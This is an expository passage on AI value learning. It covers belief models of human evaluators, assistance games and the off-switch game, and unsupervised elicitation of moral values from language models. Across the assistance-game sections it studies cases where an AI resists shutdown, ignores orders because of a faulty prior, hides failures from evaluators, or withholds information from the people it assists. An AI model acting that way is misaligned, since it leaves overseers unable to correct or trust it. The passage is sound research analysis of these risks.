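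Designers can also remove ambiguity by ruling out some values in advance. Lang and Forré give an example in which a hand has to press a button on a 2 × 2 grid while the evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell some positions from their mirror images. Her feedback would be the same if she secretly gave 1 point for pressing in one position and took away 1 point for pressing in its mirror image. If the designers assume that she doesn't care which way round the scene is, they rule out this possibility and the model becomes complete. That assumption is reasonable for pressing a button, but it would be a bad one for choosing which kidney to remove. The designers can't learn from her feedback which kind of case they are in, so this is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

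### Belief models that nobody has to write down

Nobody could list all the features a real person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore show that an AI can use a different belief model if that model "covers" the true one. A model covers the true one if, whatever the person's values are, it can reproduce both the true value of every outcome and all of her feedback.

Suppose the AI has no features for "grasped" and "in front", but has features for whether the hand is near the ball and whether it is touching the ball. A real grasp has both features, while a fake has only the first. The evaluator believes both are present when she watches the front camera, but only "near" when she watches a fake on the side camera. She rates the first case 10 and the second 0, which implies that being near is worth 0 and touching is worth 10. The AI then values real and fake grasps correctly without using her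 concepts.

This works because her features are simple sums and differences of the AI's. "Grasped" is the same as "touching", and "in front" is "near" minus "touching". Lang and Forré prove that such a linear translation is enough for covering, as long as the same translation works for both what happened and what she believed. If the covering model is also complete, it implies the true values for outcomes. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one, but its ambiguity is never smaller and often larger, so the AI may need more varied feedback.

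Lang and Forré suggest that foundation models, which are large AI models trained on very broad data, could supply the features. A foundation model turns whatever it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers, which is the kind of translation the theory needs. The proposal has three steps:

1. Give a foundation model what the evaluator saw, and adapt it so that its activations reflect what she would believe.
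2. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sums predict her feedback.
3. Give the unadapted model the full record of what the AI did, apply the same weights, and train the AI on the resulting scores.

Nobody has to know what any of the activations mean or ask the model what happened. The model's answer might only describe what a human would believe happened.

This works only if the unadapted model recognises things that the evaluator misses. Lang and Forré assume it will, because they intend the proposal for overseeing future AI systems that are more capable than people.

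The harder part is giving the adapted model the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to do so and call this the most speculative part of their proposal.

The simplest version applies when the evaluator lacks information that she would understand if she had it, as with a badly placed camera. The designers can then use the same model in both steps and restrict its input in the first. This is almost the same as ordinary RLHF, except that the system learning from her feedback receives only what she saw. In Lang and colleagues' analysis of ordinary RLHF, that system receives the full record, so it learns to treat the errors hidden from her as things she approved of. The change is easy to make and seems worthwhile even if the rest of the proposal fails.

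This correction doesn't help when the evaluator sees everything but misunderstands it, like the reviewer who overlooks a security hole. For such cases, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or training it to do so. But a model can imitate a mistake in what it writes while its activations still encode the truth. Researchers have sometimes been able to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true even when the model's answer was false. If the adapted model's activations still encode the security hole, the second step will attribute the reviewer's approval to the hole, and the AI will learn to add more of them. More encouragingly, Lang and Forré cite a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose activations also helped predict brain activity in people doing the same task.

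Their last suggestion is to use an earlier, less capable version of the same model, in the hope that it misses what people miss. But a model that is worse than people overall may still be better at spotting some kinds of security hole. The earlier version's activations would also have to mean the same as those of the finished model, or the weights would not carry over.

### Checking the belief model

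Belief models have one advantage over models of what people value, in that researchers could test them even without knowing what actually happened. An evaluator who can't tell whether the hand grasped the ball can still say whether she thinks it did. Researchers could ask many evaluators what they think happened and compare their answers with the belief model's predictions.

The answer key would be incomplete, because researchers can ask only about features they have thought of. Asking also changes the answers, since someone who has just been asked "Is the hand really touching the ball?" will look more carefully at the next video. Beliefs also change as people get to know an AI. Lang and colleagues point out that if the evaluator knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly, her misjudgements would cancel out on average. Real evaluators will fall short of that, and researchers using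 a belief model that fitted them in January may misread their feedback in June, after the evaluators have learned of a few hidden errors.

A good fit to the evaluator's feedback wouldn't show that the belief model was right. If she rates a faked grasp 10, she may have thought it was real and like grasps, or she may have seen that it was fake and like fakes. Both explanations predict the same rating. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with beliefs in place of the planner. Lang and Forré also describe a trivial belief model with a single feature, "goodness". It always fits, but the designers would already have to know how good every outcome is to specify it.

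The best test would be to check the inferred values directly in cases where researchers know everything that happened, such as simulations. Lang and Forré recommend starting with simulated people whose features and beliefs the researchers have chosen. They also suggest examining the internals of an adapted foundation model to see whether its features match those an evaluator would notice. Such tests could show that the method works when someone has the full record and understands it. They would be weaker evidence about work that no one understands, where people's beliefs may be wrong in ways nobody has had a chance to study.

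As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tried the foundation-model proposal. A related paper, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), examines what evaluators believe about an AI's abilities. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An evaluator who expects the car to drive perfectly after training will prefer the cliff road, but if the car turns out to be clumsy, her preference may lead it to drive off the cliff. In a study with human participants, changing their beliefs about the AI's abilities beforehand significantly changed their preferences. A belief model would therefore have to include what people think the AI can do as well as what they think it did. Otherwise, an AI might infer that someone who chose the longer road because she doubted the car's abilities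 simply likes longer roads.

In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) prove an upper bound on the error in a learned reward function when the learning system must estimate a hidden state of the world. One part of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, while another depends on how wrong the system's estimates are and remains no matter how many comparisons people make. The theory covers the system's own beliefs about the hidden state, but the same probably holds for its estimates of an evaluator's beliefs. In the example with the 99% sure evaluator, a thousand more ratings of the same video would only make the AI more confident that a fake is worth 5.

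Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that belief models will scale. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, they object that existing versions need someone to specify the evaluator's possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for the open-ended tasks AI agents now do. Foundation models were supposed to remove that need, but the objection is a serious one until someone shows that they can. Researchers have also done theoretical work on partial views in assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows.

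In 2017, OpenAI solved its own problem by adding thick white lines to the video, so that evaluators could judge depth and see whether the hand had reached the ball. This didn't require a model of the evaluators' beliefs. When a better view is this easy to provide, people should use it, because they can confirm for themselves that it works. A belief model would be more useful where a clear view is possible but impractical to get every time, such as when a security expert needs a week to review one program properly. The expert's occasional reviews could teach the AI how much people mind each kind of flaw, and the AI could apply this to the thousands of programs that reviewers only skim.

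## Assistance games, in which the AI helps a person whose goal it must infer

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI working alongside a person, in which both share one reward function that only the person knows. The AI can ask her about anything unclear, and she can show it what she wants, whereas an AI that learns from recorded clicks or ratings has only the evidence they contain.

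Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by:

- a set of states the world can be in
- one set of actions for the person and another for the AI
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a parameter θ (theta), which describes what the person wants and which only she can see
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive and which depends on the state, her action, the AI's action and θ
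- a prior, meaning the starting probabilities of each state and each θ, which both players know
- a discount factor for later rewards.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the AI watches someone who acts as if she were alone. In an assistance game, the AI's objective from the start is to maximise her reward, but it has to act while still unsure what that reward is. It therefore gains by asking questions when the answers would change what it does, and she gains by teaching it, without anyone having to program either behaviour separately.

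Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. She can make two items, and then the AI can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Alone, she would make two paperclips. An AI that started with no idea of her preferences would infer from this only that she prefers paperclips. It would estimate a paperclip's value at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the AI concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person teaches by doing nothing for a turn, because picking up an ingredient would probably mislead the robot about the recipe.

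An AI that doesn't expect a person to teach it can be impossible to correct. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side. The other possible shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot starts out 70% sure that she wants the other shape. If she puts her block on top, she confirms its mistake. If she puts it at the side, the robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have done the same half the time. It is still 54% sure that she wants the other shape, so it adds a block on top and completes that shape.

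A robot that expects teaching would reason that someone who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top to make that clear, so it would take a block at the side to mean the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, this kind of reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in one step. But the robot could get the goal wrong if someone who wanted the other shape put her block at the side without thinking about what it would infer.

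### Why an uncertain AI would let people switch it off

Uncertainty about the goal can also give an AI a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider an AI that could take an action worth U to a person or be switched off, which is worth 0. U may be positive or negative, and the AI doesn't know which. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the AI off.

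If she always decides correctly, she allows the action only when U is positive. The AI's options are then worth, on average,

acting at once = E[U]

deferring to her = E[max(U, 0)]

Deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. But if she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 7.1, so the AI should act without asking her. The outcome depends on how confident the AI is:

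| AI's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 20% of the time | Error rate above which the AI should not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9 | 7.1 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 9.85 | 9.9 | 7.91 | 0.5% |

An AI is sometimes right to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. An AI that always deferred could also never correct anyone, as the more ambitious versions of value learning are meant to do. But the AI decides whether to defer using its own estimates of how good the action is and how often the person errs, and if these are wrong, it may ignore her when she is right.

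The type of error matters as well as the rate. If the person is noisily rational with β = 1, she would block the good action about once in 22,000 times and allow the bad one about 0.7% of the time, because both mistakes are serious. The AI should then ask her. A flat error rate may be more realistic for a decision about a thirty-year pension reform, since high stakes don't make the right answer easier to see.

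An AI shouldn't consult even a perfect judge if asking does more harm than good. In the example, an AI that is 90% confident gains only 0.5 by asking her, so it shouldn't interrupt her if the interruption reduces the payoff by more than that. An AI is corrigible if it is willing to let people correct it or switch it off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that an AI can also stop deferring when the game repeats, though it suggests that "near-corrigible" behaviour might still prevent the worst outcomes.

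### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with about 10^400 possible goals. In this game, an AI helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten types of block, including air. The person sees the plan for the house but the AI doesn't. Both gain 1 point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point whenever either does so incorrectly.

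An AI trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, didn't know the plan, so most of its early moves were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. Even with several adjustments, it built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. Its neural network outputs which action to take, how well the game is likely to go from here, which block belongs at each position, and what the person will do next. The search uses the last two outputs to simulate the results of each of the AI's possible actions. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

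The AI needed a simulated person to practise with, and the choice of simulation mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. One that approximated noisy rationality predicted real players' actions very poorly and finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. The best simulation, which combined planning with imitation of five real players recorded over 18 sessions, finished 26%.

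In the final study, 16 people each built a house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an AI trained to imitate a human assistant, and with an expert human assistant. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

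This is good evidence that assistance games can work with very large numbers of goals. The comparison with imitation is less conclusive, because the imitator learned to assist from only nine sessions with a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

The houses were also very easy to check. Players saw the plan as a transparent blueprint over the building site, so they could tell whether each block was right. During training, the AI was scored against the complete, real plan. AssistanceZero saved people work, but the study didn't test whether it could infer a goal when people can't check whether that goal has been met.

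Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a person with a task, a second would assist, and a third would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the judge would set the reward, the assistant would have less to gain from fooling the simulated person. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. But this moves the difficulty to the judge or the tests. If the task were to advise someone on whether to leave their job, the judge model would need a way to recognise good advice.

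### When the person cannot see what the AI sees

In Minecraft, the player and the AI could both see the whole building site. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study games in which each side may see only part of what happens. They ask whether an AI that fully shares a person's goal would ever interfere with what she sees, that is, choose an action that gives her less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

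An AI never needs to do this if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. Suppose it installs software, which works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it. If the AI turns on logging, she can run it only when the installation worked, which raises the average to 0.5. The AI reveals its failures because its reward depends on how the experiment goes rather than on how good its work looks to her. In Lang and colleagues' similar example, RLHF taught the AI to hide its failures.

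The result changes when the AI knows something the person doesn't. Suppose the person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the AI knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games like this one, every optimal solution requires the AI to interfere.

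What she learns from the shorter list depends on what she knows about the AI. If she knows that it removes incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal AI never has to interfere when we account for what she could infer if she knew its whole policy. The AI also doesn't need to shorten the list if it can send her unlimited messages without penalty, but real messages take time to read, and she may not understand them.

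The AI may also interfere to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that are both good for ordinary processing, and the AI will later choose for her between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics processing. The AI could make one of her two options look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. If she and the AI can communicate freely in both directions, it doesn't need to do this.

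A third incentive comes from the assumed model of human choice. Suppose a person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, she picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. With the manual, she picks it 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86, so the AI should show her the summary.

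The benefit of withholding information comes entirely from the formula used to model human error. A real person who has read which setting is better might pick it every time, however small the difference. If the designers chose the wrong formula, the AI may withhold information for a benefit that doesn't exist. Emmons and colleagues didn't test this with people. In their simulation of a person choosing among five products almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four, which amounts to making the choice for the person.

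These results make an AI's behaviour harder to interpret. A person who discovers that an AI has been hiding information may lack the information to tell whether it was hiding failures or helping her choose. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. A belief model could help an AI interpret feedback from someone with a partial view, but it wouldn't reveal to that person what the AI had left out.

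### Private information and the off switch

Private information can also give an AI a reason not to wait for permission, even when the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI writes code to delete some files. Only the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code is the old type or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

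| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which type of code it has written. She should refuse if she has version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The overall average is then 1. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because she then knows that the code is new whenever it asks. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

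If the AI could tell her the type of code, it could defer every time and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that limiting communication or giving the person more information can make the AI defer less often. In one variant, the AI always asks when she knows only the first digit of her system's version number. Knowing the full number makes a better plan possible, and under the new best plan the AI runs one type of code without asking.

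In each of these cases, skipping the question gives her a better result on average, so the AI isn't acting against her. However, Garber and colleagues note that the payoff in such a game may not represent everything a person cares about. If she also cares about being asked, the numbers in the table don't include that.

### What the 2026 learning guarantees assume

These theorems describe the best strategies, but a real person and AI would first have to find them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods that guarantee the two will learn to work together well over many rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts. The AI sees only her action and responds, and both then receive a reward.

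They compare the total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on this average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the AI agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows no faster than about T^(1/2), and halving the bound on the average takes only about four times as many rounds. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless RP equals NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that seem to have none.

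The guarantee requires finite sets of preferences and actions. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the AI does. She also has to follow a particular learning algorithm, and real people probably won't.

The most important assumption for hard-to-check goods is that the AI sees the true reward after every round. This is reasonable if the reward is a correctly placed block. But an AI advising on pensions would need someone to tell it how good each reform had been, and if people could do that reliably, they wouldn't need value learning to overcome the limits of human checking.

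### Fully updated deference

Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI never needs to ask a person who knows nothing the AI doesn't. In the original off-switch game, the person knows what she wants and the AI doesn't, so the AI has less reason to defer as it learns her goal. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, to the programme of Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that has decided to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People could correct its choice of colour but not its goal of making paperclips.

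In the off-switch example, suppose the AI is 99% confident that an action is good when a person tells it to stop, and it expects that person to err 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls only to about 96%, so it still expects the action to be worth about 9.4 and goes ahead. If it had started at 50% confidence, the same objection would have lowered its confidence to 20%, and it would have stopped. An AI that expects to become more confident may also resist shutdown earlier, because staying on would let it finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

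If the AI's conclusions are correct, this does no harm. But an error in its prior or in its model of the person is dangerous, because the AI uses both to interpret everything she does. If its prior allows only for values based on pleasure, it will interpret her concern about the sleuth's undiscovered failure as evidence about what people enjoy, no matter how often she explains. Spizzirri notes that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether she has one.

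*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that such an error can do damage even while the AI is still uncertain. In its example, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the AI believe that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. The AI then prefers the risky option under every value of θ it considers possible, so it ignores the person's instructions, including an order to shut down. In 5% of cases, this leads to the loss of 50. The off-switch theorems don't apply here because they assume that the AI's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence.

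One reply is that the objection concerns wrong priors and wrong models of people rather than deference. If the prior gives some weight to the person's true values and the model of her is right, enough evidence should lead the AI to those values, or at least to values that predict the same behaviour. This seems correct, but it means designers still have to specify how people err, even if the AI is uncertain about the person's values. Having the AI ask questions doesn't solve this problem either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also covers how a person would answer.

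Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off, and that researchers can improve their models of people in the meantime. This could work if the AI stays uncertain for long enough and researchers notice the errors in their models. They are more likely to notice an error about chess or software than one about a good that nobody can check. Designers could also give the AI a very broad prior, so that it stays unsure about anything that might matter, but Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable.

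Designers could instead make the AI accept correction for reasons that don't depend on uncertainty. Carey recommends a shutdown mechanism that relies on one small, verified piece of code rather than on an entire prior. In his example, the person can order the safe option and shut the AI down if it disobeys, and this arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But if the AI can reach the risky option by a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work, a faulty AI will take that route.

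More recent proposals try to remove that incentive. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference and keeping the off switch available strictly above the AI's task, and proves that this works in the partially observable off-switch game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies whatever goal an AI has so that the AI accepts updates. Unlike the original off-switch result, it does not assume that the AI is already trying to serve a person's utility function.

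Either approach could let people stop an AI whose values are wrong, but they would still have to notice the problem. A Minecraft player can see a misplaced block and break it, but a voter who can't evaluate a pension reform may never find a reason to stop the AI.

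## Moral judgements drawn from language models without human labels

People often reveal more about their values in writing than in their clicks or ratings. The smoker who keeps accepting cigarettes may write in his diary that he wishes he could stop, and the man who never uses his gym membership may complain to a friend about his laziness. People also write about how things ought to be, in novels, sermons, court judgments and letters to newspapers. A language model learns by predicting vast amounts of this text, so it may learn both how people behave and the standards they use to criticise their own behaviour.

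Writing is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. If the smoker's wife reads his diary, he might write that he wants to quit when he doesn't. Designers therefore still need normative assumptions about what counts as an error, but text contains many examples of people saying that someone has made one. If a language model has learned those assumptions from text, designers may not have to write them down or collect ratings to teach them.

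### Teaching machines from moral textbooks

Earlier attempts relied on human labels. ETHICS, a dataset from 2021, has more than 130,000 scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, the pleasantness of outcomes and commonsense morality. One concerns whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports that the dataset's makers hired English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, had several people label the scenarios, and discarded ambiguous ones. Excluding these makes the test cleaner but removes many of the questions on which people most need help.

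Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, introduced Delphi, a language model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements that they describe as a moral textbook for machines. Delphi coped well with small changes of context. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. On judgements it had not seen, it agreed with the crowd 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. Jiang and colleagues concluded that AI systems need explicit moral teaching.

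Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive: it predicts what people judge to be right, not what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that gives moral verdicts inevitably creates and reinforces norms. The objection applies even more strongly to a value learner, which acts on its verdicts. Jiang and colleagues also cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics must sometimes reject widely held beliefs because they conflict with justice. Training a model only to match common judgements does not teach it to do this.

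### Whether language models already know what people value

Two years later, GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ordinary moral questions. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this was evidence about how hard value learning is. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long warned that it would be difficult to write down a function that ranks outcomes as people do. In one of their stories, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it.

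Barnett claimed that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and could do so in text that anyone could read. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model about any outcome and use its answers as an adequate "human value function", or value model.

One reply is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A con artist may understand his victim's values perfectly. Barnett quotes Nate Soares, a researcher at the institute, who recalls that people always expected a capable AI to work out what humans value and thought the hard part was making it care. Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares. He claims only that specifying the goal has turned out to be easier than the institute suggested, which leaves the problem of getting an AI to pursue it. This limited claim seems right. If people use the value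 model only to score another AI's plans, the value model's own motives matter less, as long as it answers honestly.

Another reply is that matching ordinary moral judgement isn't always enough. A value learner that pursues hard-to-check goods needs more than an average person's verdict on them, because people judge those goods least reliably. Barnett thinks it would be unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than people have. That is fair if the aim is to avoid disasters that anyone would recognise, such as the genie's.

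Even for ordinary goods, a value model that does well in conversation may fail when an AI optimises against it. Suppose the model greatly overrates one plan in a thousand. Someone who asks it about ten plans has only about a 1% chance of encountering an overrated one. An AI that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about a thousand of them, and will probably choose one.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

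If a language model already has the right concepts, people may only need a way to elicit them. Unsupervised elicitation aims to do this by having the model label cases using its own concepts, without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) and applies it to pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants.

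They illustrate the method with four claims, each of which the model must label true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a test of one's code is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the test.

ICM scores every possible set of labels, mainly by "mutual predictability". For each claim, the algorithm shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability that the model gives to this claim's label. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. If the labels follow an idea that the model recognises, each is easy to predict from the rest. Four labels that the model predicts with 90% probability each total 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. Four labels that it can only guess at, with 50% probability each, total 4 × ln 0.5, or about −2.77, which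 is worse.

The model could also predict every label easily if they were all "true". ICM therefore subtracts points for contradictions, such as labelling claims 1 and 2 both true:

score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

Here α (alpha) sets the balance between the two parts, and Wen and colleagues start it at 50. The best labels for the four claims are false, true, false and true.

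With 2,000 cases there are 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM instead searches for a good one:

1. Give random labels to a few cases, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another case, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this contradicts an earlier label, compare all the consistent ways of labelling the two cases and keep the one with the highest score.
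4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only some of the time.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Accepting some bad changes keeps the search from getting stuck on a mediocre set of labels. The algorithm accepts fewer bad changes as it goes on. With Wen and colleagues' settings, it keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 points about 61% of the time at the start, but only about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Researchers can then train the model on the resulting labels.

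Reversing all four labels would give an equally consistent set in which lying is labelled harmless and honesty harmful. Consistency can't rule this out, just as behaviour can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner with a reversed reward function. ICM depends on the model assigning the ordinary labels a higher probability, presumably because the people who wrote its training text mostly used "harmless" in the ordinary way. The method therefore still relies on human judgement, taken from text that people wrote for other reasons rather than from grades they gave an AI.

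### Where the method beat people

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on labels that came with the data:

| Task | ICM's labels | Labels supplied with the data | Source of the test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | Known solutions, with an AI checking the steps |
| Is this answer true? (questions about common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% | The benchmark |
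| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | Majority vote of four people |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | What the bloggers said about themselves |

ICM came close to the correct labels on mathematics and common misconceptions. It did slightly better than ordinary human labels on helpfulness, where each training label came from one person.

The blog task matters most for the checking bottleneck. Wen and colleagues chose it because language models are far better at it than people. Five people who labelled 100 pairs of posts were right only 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time without human labels to learn from, so it did better than the people who would otherwise have supplied them.

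The labellers didn't know the bloggers' gender, but Wen and colleagues could tell that the model was right because the bloggers had stated it themselves. Nobody has a similar record of whether the sleuth's undiscovered failure made her life go worse.

The method can also draw out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and asked a model to pick the better of two poems, only one of which mentioned the sun. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the task indicated this person's taste. For the woman deciding whether to move closer to her parents, the method might recover what people generally think about careers and families, but not how much her own career means to her.

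In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as a chat assistant. This version scored about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another AI model that Anthropic uses in training, so they reflect only that model's judgement. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its principles as intended. Later stress tests have tried such methods on harder cases.

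### Applying the method to morality

In January 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether ICM could elicit moral judgements. They used four open models that were small or already old: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. Today's leading models would probably do better.

On 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time for every model. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the smallest Llama model directly, it did little better than guessing. ICM also did better than versions of the models trained as chatbots, and about as well as models trained on the crowd's labels. This suggests that pretrained models contain much more moral knowledge than simple questions reveal, and that GPT-3's poor score compared with Delphi's may have been partly a failure to draw that knowledge out.

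The models could have memorized some of this knowledge, because the Norm Bank and its sources were public before training. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't inspect Llama's training data for overlap.

Results on ETHICS varied with the type of question. For the smaller Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality and from about 58% to 80% on duty and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian items. The larger Llama model reached 82% on utilitarian items, and Mistral reached 60%.

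The task in these utilitarian items is to pick the more pleasant of two outcomes. In one pair, someone spends an afternoon playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles whenever he is caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The task in the commonsense items is only to judge whether an act was clearly wrong. Comparing outcomes is much closer to what a value model has to do, so ICM was weakest on the questions that matter most for value learning.

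Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the models for social bias using a method from the Delphi project. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "women have the right to equal pay". They counted an error whenever a model denied a group one of these rights. The error rate was about 12% for the pretrained models, about 10% for the chatbots and 4.1% for ICM's labels.

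The answer key here is a declaration of ideals rather than a poll, so this test comes closer to measuring whether a model can do better than ordinary opinion. But some of the errors may not be real. For example, an answer denying that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may reflect North Korean law. All the models made fewer errors when the sentences said that people "should" have a right.

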